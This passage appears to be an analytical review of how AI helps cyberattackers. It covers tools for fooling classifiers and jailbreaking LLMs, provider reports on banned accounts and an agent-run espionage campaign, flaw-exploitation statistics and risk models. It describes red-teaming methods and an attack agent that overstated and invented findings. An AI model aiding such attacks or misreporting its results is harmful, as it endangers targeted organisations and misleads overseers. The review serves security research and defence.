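The paper's headline gains, over 30 percent in speed and more than fivefold in fooling rate, come from different versions of the tool. The fastest version cut the time per question by 37 percent and tripled the fooling rate. The most effective at fooling the model increased the fooling rate 5.1 times but saved only 8 percent of the time. The two versions therefore produced roughly the same number of working attacks per hour.

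In the ordinary-question conditions, most of the gain came from choosing which candidates to suggest. When the tool only offered more candidates, workers finished 34 percent sooner but fooled the model no more often, so the time per fooling question fell by about a third. When it picked out candidates that a question-answering model was likely to get wrong, workers saved almost no time but fooled the model nearly seven times as often, which cut the time per fooling question by about 85 percent. The factor of seven is approximate because it depends on a rate of 0.6 percent, or only six questions in a thousand.

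The tool helped with variant generation by offering more candidates. Picking the promising ones was closer to refinement, since the tool used a model's responses to decide which attempts were worth a person's time. These stages overlap with coming up with ideas, because the tool wrote whole questions and so supplied some of the ideas too. Selection also required a model on which candidates could be tested easily. An attacker with a copy of the target, or something similar, could do the same, but one who can reach the target only through a monitored service would have to use real attempts to test candidates.

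### An editing tool for attacking a text classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to flag story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. Contractors then tried to write continuations that described an injury but that the classifier rated as safe. They used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When they clicked on a word, it showed possible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. The replacements came from a language model that filled in blanks, so the help was narrower than that of a modern LLM assistant, which could discuss how to approach the problem.

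The researchers also hardened the classifier by training it on failures that people had already found and on paraphrases of them. They then timed how long contractors took to fool each version.

| Classifier | Minutes per failure without the tool (95% interval) | Minutes per failure with the tool (95% interval) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) | 7 minutes, or 35% |
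| Hardened | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) | 18 minutes, or 41% |

The two percentages are too uncertain to tell apart, since the interval around the 44-minute figure alone would allow a saving of 16 to 61 percent. In minutes, though, the tool saved more than twice as much on the hardened classifier. Hardening added 24 minutes to an unaided search, and the tool then cut 18. A defender who tested the hardened classifier only against unaided people would overestimate how long people with such a tool would need to fool it.

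The paper includes a log of one attack, which the researchers chose as an illustration. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes, and most of the large drops followed replacements that the tool had suggested. Twice, the score rose after the person rewrote something by hand, and further suggestions lowered it again. The person seems to have kept the story coherent while the tool found wording that the classifier missed.

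The tool gave no advice about what kind of injury the classifier might overlook, and the results depended heavily on who was searching. Most of the contractors' successes only implied an injury, and many were borderline. After about an hour of attempts with the same tool, one of the researchers found a passage in which a character plainly dies. Ziegler and colleagues say that members of their team used different rules of thumb from the contractors' when searching. This is a single case, but it suggests that the tool sped up generating and refining variants and left coming up with ideas to the person.

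The time saved may not carry over to other targets. The tool needed the classifier's exact scores and access to its internal calculations to rank replacements and highlight words, and outsiders don't have these for most commercial models. The timings also don't reflect how severe each failure was. One researcher rated the severity of ten examples per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had beaten, and tended to rate those that beat the hardened classifier as milder.

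### Suggestions from LLMs

Later tools use LLMs, which can propose a whole line of attack as well as a replacement word. One of them, AdaTest, takes tests that a person has written, proposes similar ones, and adapts its proposals to the tests that the target fails. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* reports that machine-learning experts randomly assigned to AdaTest found about five times as many failures per minute as those assigned to CheckList, an earlier tool for tests that people design themselves. This is a larger gain than Ziegler and colleagues measured, but AdaTest differs from CheckList in several ways, so it is hard to tell from this result which stage improved.

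In a follow-up study, *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), six employees of a technology company each spent half an hour with an extended version of AdaTest that also let them ask for tests in plain language. Three tested a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and three tested a question-answering bot. Tests written by the LLM exposed about four-fifths of the failures found in the first task and nearly two-thirds of those in the second.

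The person had often supplied the idea behind those tests. In the question-answering task, participants began mostly from their own experience. One started with simple sums after noticing a child's maths book nearby. Later, they increasingly found surprising answers to the LLM's tests and followed these up as new kinds of failure. Counting failures by who wrote the text would therefore credit the LLM with some of the person's ideas and miss some ideas that the person got from the LLM.

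In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied 11 people who test generative AI for a living. In the first ten minutes, the participants rewrote prompts by hand to make a model produce harmful output. In the next ten, they used a tool that rewrote prompts according to fixed lists of risks and attack styles. In the last thirty, they described a character, and an LLM rewrote the prompts to suit that character. They could edit its rewrites and ask for suggestions on what to change next.

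All the participants said the tool took their prompts in directions they would not have thought of, even though they had written the characters themselves. Five said the suggestions led them to ideas that the suggestions didn't contain. One treated the suggestions as useful to look at but not to follow strictly. This is some evidence that the tool helps with ideation, but it is self-reported. Everyone also did the three sessions in the same order, so, as in Meta's trial, the tool's effect can't be separated from the effect of practice.

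In the last session, participants who made more edits to the LLM's prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), and those who invented more characters had fewer (−0.68). One person made nine edits and succeeded four times. Another invented more characters than anyone else, made three edits and never succeeded. Deng and colleagues suggest that working further on a prompt works better than inventing another character, which would favour refinement over ideation.

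One would also expect these correlations if editing didn't improve the prompts at all, since each edited prompt is another attempt. If every edited prompt had a 30 percent chance of working, nine edits would produce 2.7 successes on average and three would produce 0.9. Time spent on characters also leaves less time for edits, so the two correlations may not be separate findings. The success rate per attempt would be more informative than the number of successes, but with 11 people even that would be imprecise.

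### Whether suggestions narrow what people try

A suggestion tool can widen each person's search while narrowing the group's. Suppose ten people each think of three ideas on their own, and the group has 20 after removing repeats. If the tool suggests the same four ideas to everyone and each person adds one of their own, each person tries five ideas but the group has at most 14. This may be why penetration testers converged on one entry point.

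People working without suggestions can be repetitive too. According to *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers who attack LLMs tend to rely on templates that add little coverage. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that existing collections of attack prompts were often repetitive and covered few kinds of harm. Those who had collected new attacks from people attributed the variety of those attacks to using different participants and tasks, and to people's creativity.

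People don't necessarily copy the hints they are given. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), participants used prompt templates and a card listing six kinds of strategy to look for model biases about groups they belonged to. They adapted the templates to discrimination they had experienced, and said that examples closer to their own situation would have helped more. But one participant used the same strategy from the card in five of eight attacks, though with a different setting each time. An LLM did not generate these hints, so the study shows how people use suggestions in general, not whether an LLM's suggestions are more similar to each other than a person's.

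In *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024), Yeh, Ren and colleagues tested LLM suggestions with 18 professional red teamers at Apple. Their tool showed 1,000 existing test prompts as points on a map, with similar prompts close together. People could fill the gaps by asking an LLM to rewrite a chosen prompt, blending two prompts, or adding and removing themes. In about 24 minutes each, the participants produced 1,218 new prompts, or about 68 per person.

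Different people generally filled different gaps on the map, which is mild evidence that the tool didn't narrow their search. However, the researchers had asked them to increase diversity, and the map showed them where to add it. Fourteen of the 18 participants ranked LLM rewriting as the most useful method. All 18 used at least one of the tool's ready-made rewriting instructions, while only eight tried writing their own. One participant complained that the rewritten prompts kept nearly the same sentence structure. Six ran into refusals from the LLM, which may also narrow a search by removing ideas that the LLM won't write down. Yeh and colleagues had no group working without the tool and did not measure whether the prompts succeeded as attacks.

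In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, participants created 27 topics, and only two overlapped. This is weak evidence of variety, because only three people worked on each task and there was little opportunity for overlap. The participants also chose the topics themselves and used the LLM mainly to fill them with tests. Suggestions probably narrow a search less when they develop a person's idea than when they supply the idea.

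Deng and colleagues also ran their tool without people and found that reusing one good suggestion produced more successes but less variety than changing the suggestion for each prompt. Across six target models, the automated method they started from succeeded 15.3 percent of the time. Rewriting every prompt to suit one fixed expert character raised this to as much as 25.7 percent but made the prompts slightly more alike. Letting the program create new expert characters to suit each prompt gave a 22.3 percent success rate, and the prompts were more varied than with no characters.

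The diversity score in that comparison measures how many words the prompts share, regardless of whether they use the same trick. It is therefore a better measure of variant generation than of ideation. To find out whether suggestions narrow people's ideas, researchers would have to give some people shared suggestions, some people suggestions based on their own notes, and others none. They would then count the distinct techniques that worked for each person and for each group.

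## What banned accounts and threat reports show

The people in the experiments and contests were volunteers or paid testers. Companies that provide LLMs see what criminals and spies ask for, and some publish what they find. Their records cover people with real targets and motives. Because the records have no comparison group, they show what attackers use AI for but not how much it helps them.

The most detailed of these records comes from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

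### How Anthropic selected and scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. It banned others in the same period, but the researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to show what the person was doing. They summarised each account's activity and matched the behaviour in the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The catalogue has 14 broad "tactics", such as getting into a network or avoiding detection, and hundreds of narrower techniques. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

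Data from banned accounts leave out most onboarding, because someone who asks only how networks work or what a common tool does rarely looks malicious enough to ban. Onboarding is the stage where novices in RAND's trial gained the most.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or possible impact. Anthropic adds these factors because multiplying them, as security teams traditionally do, would make the whole score zero if any one of them were zero. Someone who has written working malware, for example, still gets a substantial score when there is no known victim. Guru and colleagues caution that the score measures how concerning an account is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

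### What the accounts used AI for

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities before an attack | 69% |
| Writing malware (part of the row above) | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Moving through a compromised network | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI mostly to prepare for attacks, and much less to adapt to conditions inside a live network. Moving through networks, gaining higher privileges, extracting data and causing damage together made up 8.7 percent of observations.

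Few attackers may get inside a network, so these figures don't show that AI is less useful there. Suppose that only 100 of every 1,000 attackers break into a network, and that 65 of those 100 ask an LLM how to move through it. That would be 6.5 percent of all attackers but 65 percent of those who could use the help, about the same as the share who use AI to prepare. The study does not report how many of the 832 broke into anything. Some probably never meant to, such as people who write malware for others to use. Claude may also have refused more requests about live intrusions, which would have discouraged people from making them.

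The catalogue's categories don't match the stages of a search either. In Anthropic's data, an attacker who asks why a malicious program keeps crashing would count as developing capabilities, like one who asks for 50 versions of it. The 69 percent figure is therefore little help in judging whether LLMs helped more with variant generation or with refinement. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) finds that attackers, like everyone else, use LLMs most often for research and troubleshooting. Research helps with onboarding and ideation, and troubleshooting is refinement.

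### The drift towards work inside networks

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study period to 56 percent in the second. If the two halves had about the same number of accounts, the margin of error on this 23-point rise is roughly 7 points, so chance does not explain it.

Attackers' requests changed much less than the scores. The median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed largely the same. Requests to identify user accounts inside a compromised network rose 8.9 percent, and requests for automated data theft rose 6.2 percent. Requests for help developing capabilities fell 12 percent, and requests for help with phishing fell 8.6 percent.

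A modest change in scores can move many accounts across a threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the average by about 6 points would increase the share of accounts above the threshold from 33 to 56 percent.

Better detection may also have contributed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there are 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk attackers in each half of the year, and Anthropic catches 60 of the low-risk ones each time. If it caught 30 of the high-risk ones in the first half and 75 in the second, the high-risk share of its bans would rise from 33 to 56 percent with no change in what attackers do. Detection seems unlikely to have improved that much in six months, so it is probably only part of the explanation. Models also improved during the year, which would have made them more useful for difficult work inside networks.

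Guru and colleagues also found that the riskiest attackers were the most likely to use AI inside networks. The 54 accounts that used it to move through a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This may be partly circular, because the researchers say their scoring gives such activities the highest risk weight. When they checked technical skill for circularity, removing it from the score barely changed the ranking of accounts, and it correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28). They report no similar check for activity inside networks.

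The least skilled attackers used AI for about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled for about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The company takes this small gap as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves. That may be right, but the counts include failed attempts, so a beginner who failed at all 16 techniques would look almost as capable as an expert who succeeded at 20.

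### The espionage campaign of November 2025

One case received the maximum score of 100. It was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

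The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers and fewer than several low-risk ones. Its tools were mostly ordinary ones that anyone can download. The group was unusual in using an agent to link the stages of the attack. The agent looked for weaknesses, tested them, read the results and chose what to do next, so nobody had to carry information from one step to another. A catalogue of techniques doesn't record these links, so an attacker who asks a chatbot 30 separate questions can have the same profile as one whose agent takes 30 connected steps.

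People still chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials, and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. If the shortest review went with the shortest agent run and the longest with the longest, the person accounted for 3 or 4 percent of the working time. But the most important decisions can take little time, as when testers in Yu and colleagues' trial sent a stalled agent to a different target.

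The agent also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported obtaining credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check every result, and in 2025 Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

This group stood out for how much of the attack sequence it let the agent run. Using an agent was common among the 832 accounts, 80 percent of which used Claude Code, and the choice of interface made no clear difference to risk. But this is a single case, and the score counts both the model's contribution and the impact, so a successful autonomous attack would rank near the top by definition.

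How much the agent added is unknown, because Anthropic has no record of what the same people achieved without AI. A well-resourced state group could probably have broken into some of these organisations by hand, in which case the agent mainly helped it attack many at once.

### Later reports from AI providers

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described agents as a normal part of the attacks the company investigates. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The espionage group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals.

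Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so comparing them with the 832 accounts wouldn't show how much more autonomous attacks have become. They do show that real attackers have used agents at each of the core stages of a search. For ideation and testing, one group had agents look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock, and one of these searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Two of the group's members were undergraduates, who could hardly have worked at this scale by hand. For variant generation, a criminal repeated one successful approach, with slight changes, against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. For refinement, agents in a third case rebuilt a spy group's malware whenever security products detected it, using the detections as feedback.

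The September report also tries to assess uplift in speed, scale and depth, but it relies on the investigators' estimate of what the attackers could have done without AI. For example, they write that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. Their experience investigating attacks makes them well placed to judge this, but they work for a company that sells the model and promotes it as powerful.

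The clearest case of AI involvement in finding a flaw that criminals meant to use comes from Google. In May 2026, its Threat Intelligence Group reported the first attack program for a previously unknown flaw that it believes was developed with AI. The criminals had planned to use the program on many targets, and Google may have stopped them by alerting the maker of the flawed software. The flaw was a mistaken assumption in the software's logic. Ordinary scanning tools tend to miss flaws of this type, but LLMs can notice them by working out what the developer intended.

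Google is highly confident that AI helped both to find this flaw and to exploit it, based on the structure and content of the attack code, which included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating. These details are good evidence that an LLM wrote the code, but much weaker evidence that one found the flaw. A person could have found it and asked an LLM to write the code, which would look the same. The type of flaw makes it plausible that an LLM found it, but doesn't prove it.

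Other providers put more emphasis on speed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and gained no new offensive capability from its models. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack* describes a Microsoft report in which people still controlled the targets, the objectives and the decision to deploy. Microsoft's annual defence report (2026) went further, listing autonomy alongside speed and scale among the things AI gives attackers. These differences may come from changes in the models or from what each company can see. For example, Anthropic sees people using a coding agent, while Microsoft mostly sees attacks on its customers.

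Each provider also sees only part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers typically combine AI with traditional tools and may use different models at different points. If an attacker uses one company's model for planning and another's inside the network, each company will record help with only one stage.

### Mistakes in AI-assisted attacks

In a talk in Dublin on 11 November 2026, Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the security company Proofpoint, called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better at hacking "marketing nonsense" (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*). She accepts that AI has made attacks faster and easier to scale, but she sees little added sophistication and many mistakes.

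Proofpoint often finds malware that doesn't work, or whose comments describe one thing while the code does another. One group used to send convincing fake government emails, but since it adopted AI, its messages no longer match their subject lines or attachments, and some are blank. In August 2026, several groups used LLMs to write attack code from the notes that accompany security updates. The code often didn't work as intended and generated so much activity that defenders could easily spot it.

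In these cases, the attackers evidently released code and emails without checking them, like the contest players who ran commands without reading them. Public collections of attack code have a similar problem. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that reviewers at the security company VulnCheck now commonly find fake AI-written attack programs for well-known flaws. Even more often, people publish a polished description as attack code when it contains no code. Much of this may come from people seeking attention, who have less reason than criminals to care whether it works.

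Larson's evidence also has a selection problem, but in the opposite direction from Anthropic's. Investigators recognise AI-written material partly by its faults, such as blank messages and comments that don't fit the code. If a careful attacker corrects an LLM's output, it looks like good human work and nobody counts it as AI. Attackers also wrote broken malware long before LLMs, and Larson gives no rate for comparison.

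AI can increase the harm attackers do even if it lowers the quality of each attempt. If an attacker used to send 100 careful emails that fooled 3 percent of recipients, and now sends 1,000 careless ones that fool 1 percent, the number of victims rises from 3 to 10. A beginner who can now carry out a mediocre attack has also become more capable, even if an expert would not consider the attack sophisticated.

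Larson and Anthropic disagree mainly about whom AI helps. Larson's view that AI is only as good as its operator is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. RAND's retest, in which an agent completed attack chains with almost no expert direction, supports Anthropic's claim for passive targets. Larson's examples come from defended targets, where sloppy work has consequences.

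### More recorded flaws and a steady share exploited

If AI mainly helped attackers by finding flaws for them, a large rise in newly found flaws, like the one in 2026, should lead to more attacks. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's count of publicly recorded software flaws passed 100,000 in November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count as 100,222 by 13 November. A separate tally had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

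VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent. The share was similar for flaws found with AI, of which attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3 percent, in the first half of the year, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

The low share suggests that attackers seldom lack a known flaw to exploit, since public records list about 70 unused flaws for every one they use. They still have to turn a flaw into a working attack and find a worthwhile target that has not yet fixed it. An LLM might help a good deal by writing working attack code from a public description, but finding another flaw would not help with those steps.

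The steady share does not show that discovery has stopped limiting attackers. At 1.4 percent, 48,150 recorded flaws would include about 670 exploited ones, and 100,222 would include about 1,400. If attackers could handle only a fixed number of flaws, doubling the supply would have halved the share. Instead, exploitation grew as fast as discovery, as one would expect if discovery had been limiting attackers or if AI sped up both.

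Direct counts of exploited flaws are therefore more informative, but they disagree. The Next Web reports VulnCheck's counts of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, and each count apparently covers half a year. Cyber Daily gives figures from Rapid7, another security company, and *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's.

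| Source of the count | What it measures | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Flaws exploited within 31 days | 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 | about 200 |
| Rapid7 | High-severity flaws disclosed | 4,268 | 8,539 |
| Rapid7 | Flaws with confirmed exploitation | slightly more than 40 | 40 |
| Google | Exploitations | – | almost 100% more |

VulnCheck's and Rapid7's counts suggest that finding flaws was not what limited attackers, because they exploited about as many as before despite having far more to choose from. Google's count suggests that it was. The companies define exploitation differently and see different attacks, so their counts may not measure the same thing.

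The share is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, deliberately does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones. More organisations can now register flaws than before, so the number of records grows even when nobody finds more flaws. The site counted 57,883 recorded flaws in the first eight months of 2026. About two-fifths of the year's total must therefore have appeared in the ten weeks or so before mid-November, and attackers have had little time to exploit those. The share could rise as they exploit more of them.

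Most people who report flaws publicly are researchers and software makers. An attacker who uses AI to find a flaw has a strong reason to keep it secret, so it enters the records only after someone else finds it or notices the attack. Published figures therefore show more about how attackers use flaws that others found than about how much AI helps attackers find new ones.

Many attackers don't need a software flaw. Most of the intrusions by one criminal collective in Anthropic's September report began with stolen credentials, and Microsoft still lists people as a heavily exploited way in. These attackers search for a password or for someone who will believe a false message, and counts of software flaws don't include that kind of search.

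## Estimates of which step limits real attacks

An attacker who steals more passwords or finds flaws faster still has to complete the rest of the attack. Suppose a gang breaks into 20 company networks a month but has only enough people to extort 10 of the companies. If an LLM doubles the break-ins to 40, the gang can choose richer companies but can still extort only 10. If an LLM instead halved the work of extortion, the gang could extort 20.

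Risk models divide an attack into steps, estimate how AI changes each one, and combine the results. These steps are phases of an intrusion rather than stages of a search, so the models indicate where in an attack more help would matter, but only indirectly what kind of help.

### A forecast from 2024

*Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024), written for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, rated how much AI already helped at each step and how much risk future improvements would bring.

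| Step | Helped skilled attackers | Helped unskilled attackers | Future risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information about the target | Maybe | Yes | Medium |
| Tricking people | Yes | Yes | High |
| Finding flaws | No | No | High |
| Gaining privileges and moving through the network | No | Maybe | Medium |
| Causing the intended damage | No | Maybe | Medium |
| Avoiding detection | No | No | High |

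The ratings were based on published research and a small experiment from June 2023, in which four people, three of whom had never programmed, played hacking games with either ChatGPT or Google. ChatGPT helped its users produce working commands faster, but they had difficulty noticing when it was wrong, as did beginners in later contests.

Hamin and Scott correctly forecast that finding flaws would become a serious risk, though they considered a large improvement in this step only moderately likely. They thought a large improvement in moving through networks was unlikely, and that rating has proved the least accurate, since agents have now completed simulated network attacks of 32 steps. In early 2024 there was no evidence that an LLM could carry out several phases of an attack by itself, and they warned that this ability would change their ratings significantly, as it now has. Separate ratings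 for each step also cannot capture the benefit of an agent that links the steps together, and that linking distinguished the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

### Google DeepMind's attack chains

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tested a model on the steps that cost attackers most. They chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown flaws, based on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and records of other incidents. They compare this set to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation, because they want to track how AI changes the cost of a typical range of attacks.

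To find the most demanding steps, the researchers studied timelines of past attacks and asked experts how much each phase had demanded of the attackers relative to the others. They then selected 50 unpublished hacking challenges that tested the skills needed at those steps. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones.

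| Skill | Success rate | Matching count |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Developing malware | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Gathering information | 11% | 1 of 9 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 6% | 1 of 16 |

If each challenge belongs to one group, only these counts fit both the percentages and the total of 11 out of 50. They are so small that one more success would have doubled either of the two lowest rates. The groups may also have differed in difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better on the challenges about avoiding detection because they depended less on long sequences of exact commands.

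When the model failed, it had often fallen back on generic strategies or kept trying minor variations of an approach that wasn't working, so it could generate variants but was poor at ideation and refinement. The researchers concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly gave attackers more speed and scale, but they had tested the model working alone, not with human attackers.

Results for later models are considerably different. In a 2026 assessment by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs, which supplied the challenges), GPT-6 Astra was better at exploiting serious flaws than at avoiding detection. The two tests are not directly comparable, but exploiting flaws was the weakest skill in 2025 and seems to have improved far more than avoiding detection, which may now be the harder part of an attack on a defended network. The 2025 test also limited the model to 30 commands per challenge, whereas AISI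 has found that agents keep making progress when they can use more computing power.

### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, tried to estimate the damage from attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances at each step.

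The researchers estimated the factors for attacks without AI from incident data, industry statistics and case studies, and had an expert review each model. To estimate AI's effect, they asked what each number would become if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts answered for one of the nine scenarios, discussed their answers, and then revised them. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

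With the best AI available in October 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues included only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so this proportion does not apply to attacks in general. The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder the skilled attackers in these scenarios. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates and so left out some of the very large losses that raise an average.

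No single factor was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought more attacks would require more infrastructure and attract more attention from the police. Among the steps of an attack, AI tended to add most to running malicious code, getting in and causing the final damage, but the pattern varied widely.

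The human experts also discussed limits that have little to do with technical skill. Some said the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is being accepted, and that one well-known gang had asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others pointed out that gangs already set ransoms by what a company can afford, so better hacking would not necessarily bring in more money per victim.

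### A ransomware scenario in numbers

The human experts assessed a scenario in which criminal groups of about ten people attack small and medium-sized companies, steal their data and encrypt it for ransom. The table gives the most likely value of each main factor. The figures with AI come from the simulated experts.

| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
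|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per group each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance of encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
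| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom if the victim pays | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |

An attack has a 6.4 percent chance of success, given the chances in the first column and four further steps that each succeed about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Ten groups making 200 attempts each a year would succeed 128 times. At about $800,000 per success, the annual damage would be about $102 million.

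Multiplying the second column in the same way gives an 11 percent chance of success and annual damage of about $260 million. No step improved by more than 11 percentage points, but together the improvements made success 1.7 times as likely. The number of groups rose by a factor of 1.2, and attempts and damage per success each rose by a factor of about 1.1, so better attacks contributed more than additional attackers. With AI that solves both benchmarks, annual damage is about $590 million.

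These totals are only a rough guide, because multiplying the most likely values ignores how uncertain and lopsided the estimates are. When Murray and colleagues drew random values from the full range of each estimate, annual damage with the AI of 2025 ranged from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, even after they excluded the most extreme 10 percent of results. Their most likely overall chance of success with that AI, 1.6 percent, is not comparable to the 6.4 percent figure, because 1.6 percent is the peak of a lopsided distribution and 6.4 percent is the product of the most likely values. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

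### Benchmarks, linked steps and defenders

No data connect a benchmark score to a criminal's chance of success, so researchers have to estimate that link entirely by judgement. They also had to simplify the benchmark results, because their model needs a single difficulty cut-off. The best agent on one benchmark had solved five tasks, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. They treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to about the same total as the ranks of the five solved tasks. They also used a benchmark of hacking puzzles to estimate ransom payments, though they acknowledged that the two are probably only weakly related.

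The simulated experts were not always consistent. In the table, their estimated chance of running malicious code falls slightly as the AI gets better. Their estimates of the chances of success were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts therefore predicted a much larger rise in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Most of this disagreement is about the number of attackers and the damage to victims, which tests of hacking skill cannot determine.

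Multiplying the success rates of the steps can also give a wrong result when success at one step is linked to success at another. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 90 percent of the time, while the rest pass each step 10 percent of the time. The average success rate is 50 percent at each step, and multiplying these averages gives 25 percent, but 41 percent of attackers pass both steps because most of those who pass the first are skilled. Murray and colleagues try to avoid this error by asking experts for the chance of passing each step given success at the previous one, but an expert who is thinking of industry averages may not make the adjustment. Murray and colleagues also count each step as a success or a failure, although a clumsy break-in can succeed and still alert the defenders.

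The models' largest omission is probably improvement in defence, which they hold constant on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. If companies used AI to fix flaws sooner and cut an attacker's chance of getting in from 66 to 40 percent, the overall chance of success would fall from 11 to 6.6 percent, almost exactly what it was without AI. The models also leave out refusals, so attackers have full use of the AI's abilities.

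### Measuring the bottlenecks

A bottleneck can be a step that takes a lot of effort or one that often fails. Writing reliable malware may take months but eventually work, while a phone call to trick an employee takes minutes and usually fails. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for steps that take a lot of effort, and SaferAI's models give most weight to steps that fail. Aguirre and colleagues advise measuring tasks where a little extra help matters most. This is closer to what defenders need, because a step can be laborious or unreliable for reasons that AI does not affect, such as a network divided into isolated parts.

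Trials of single steps could replace some of the guesses, but detecting small gains would require large trials. In the ransomware scenario, the weakest step is running malicious code, where AI raises the chance of success from 50 to 61 percent. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group, all starting at that step, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain, while RAND's trial had 157 participants in total.

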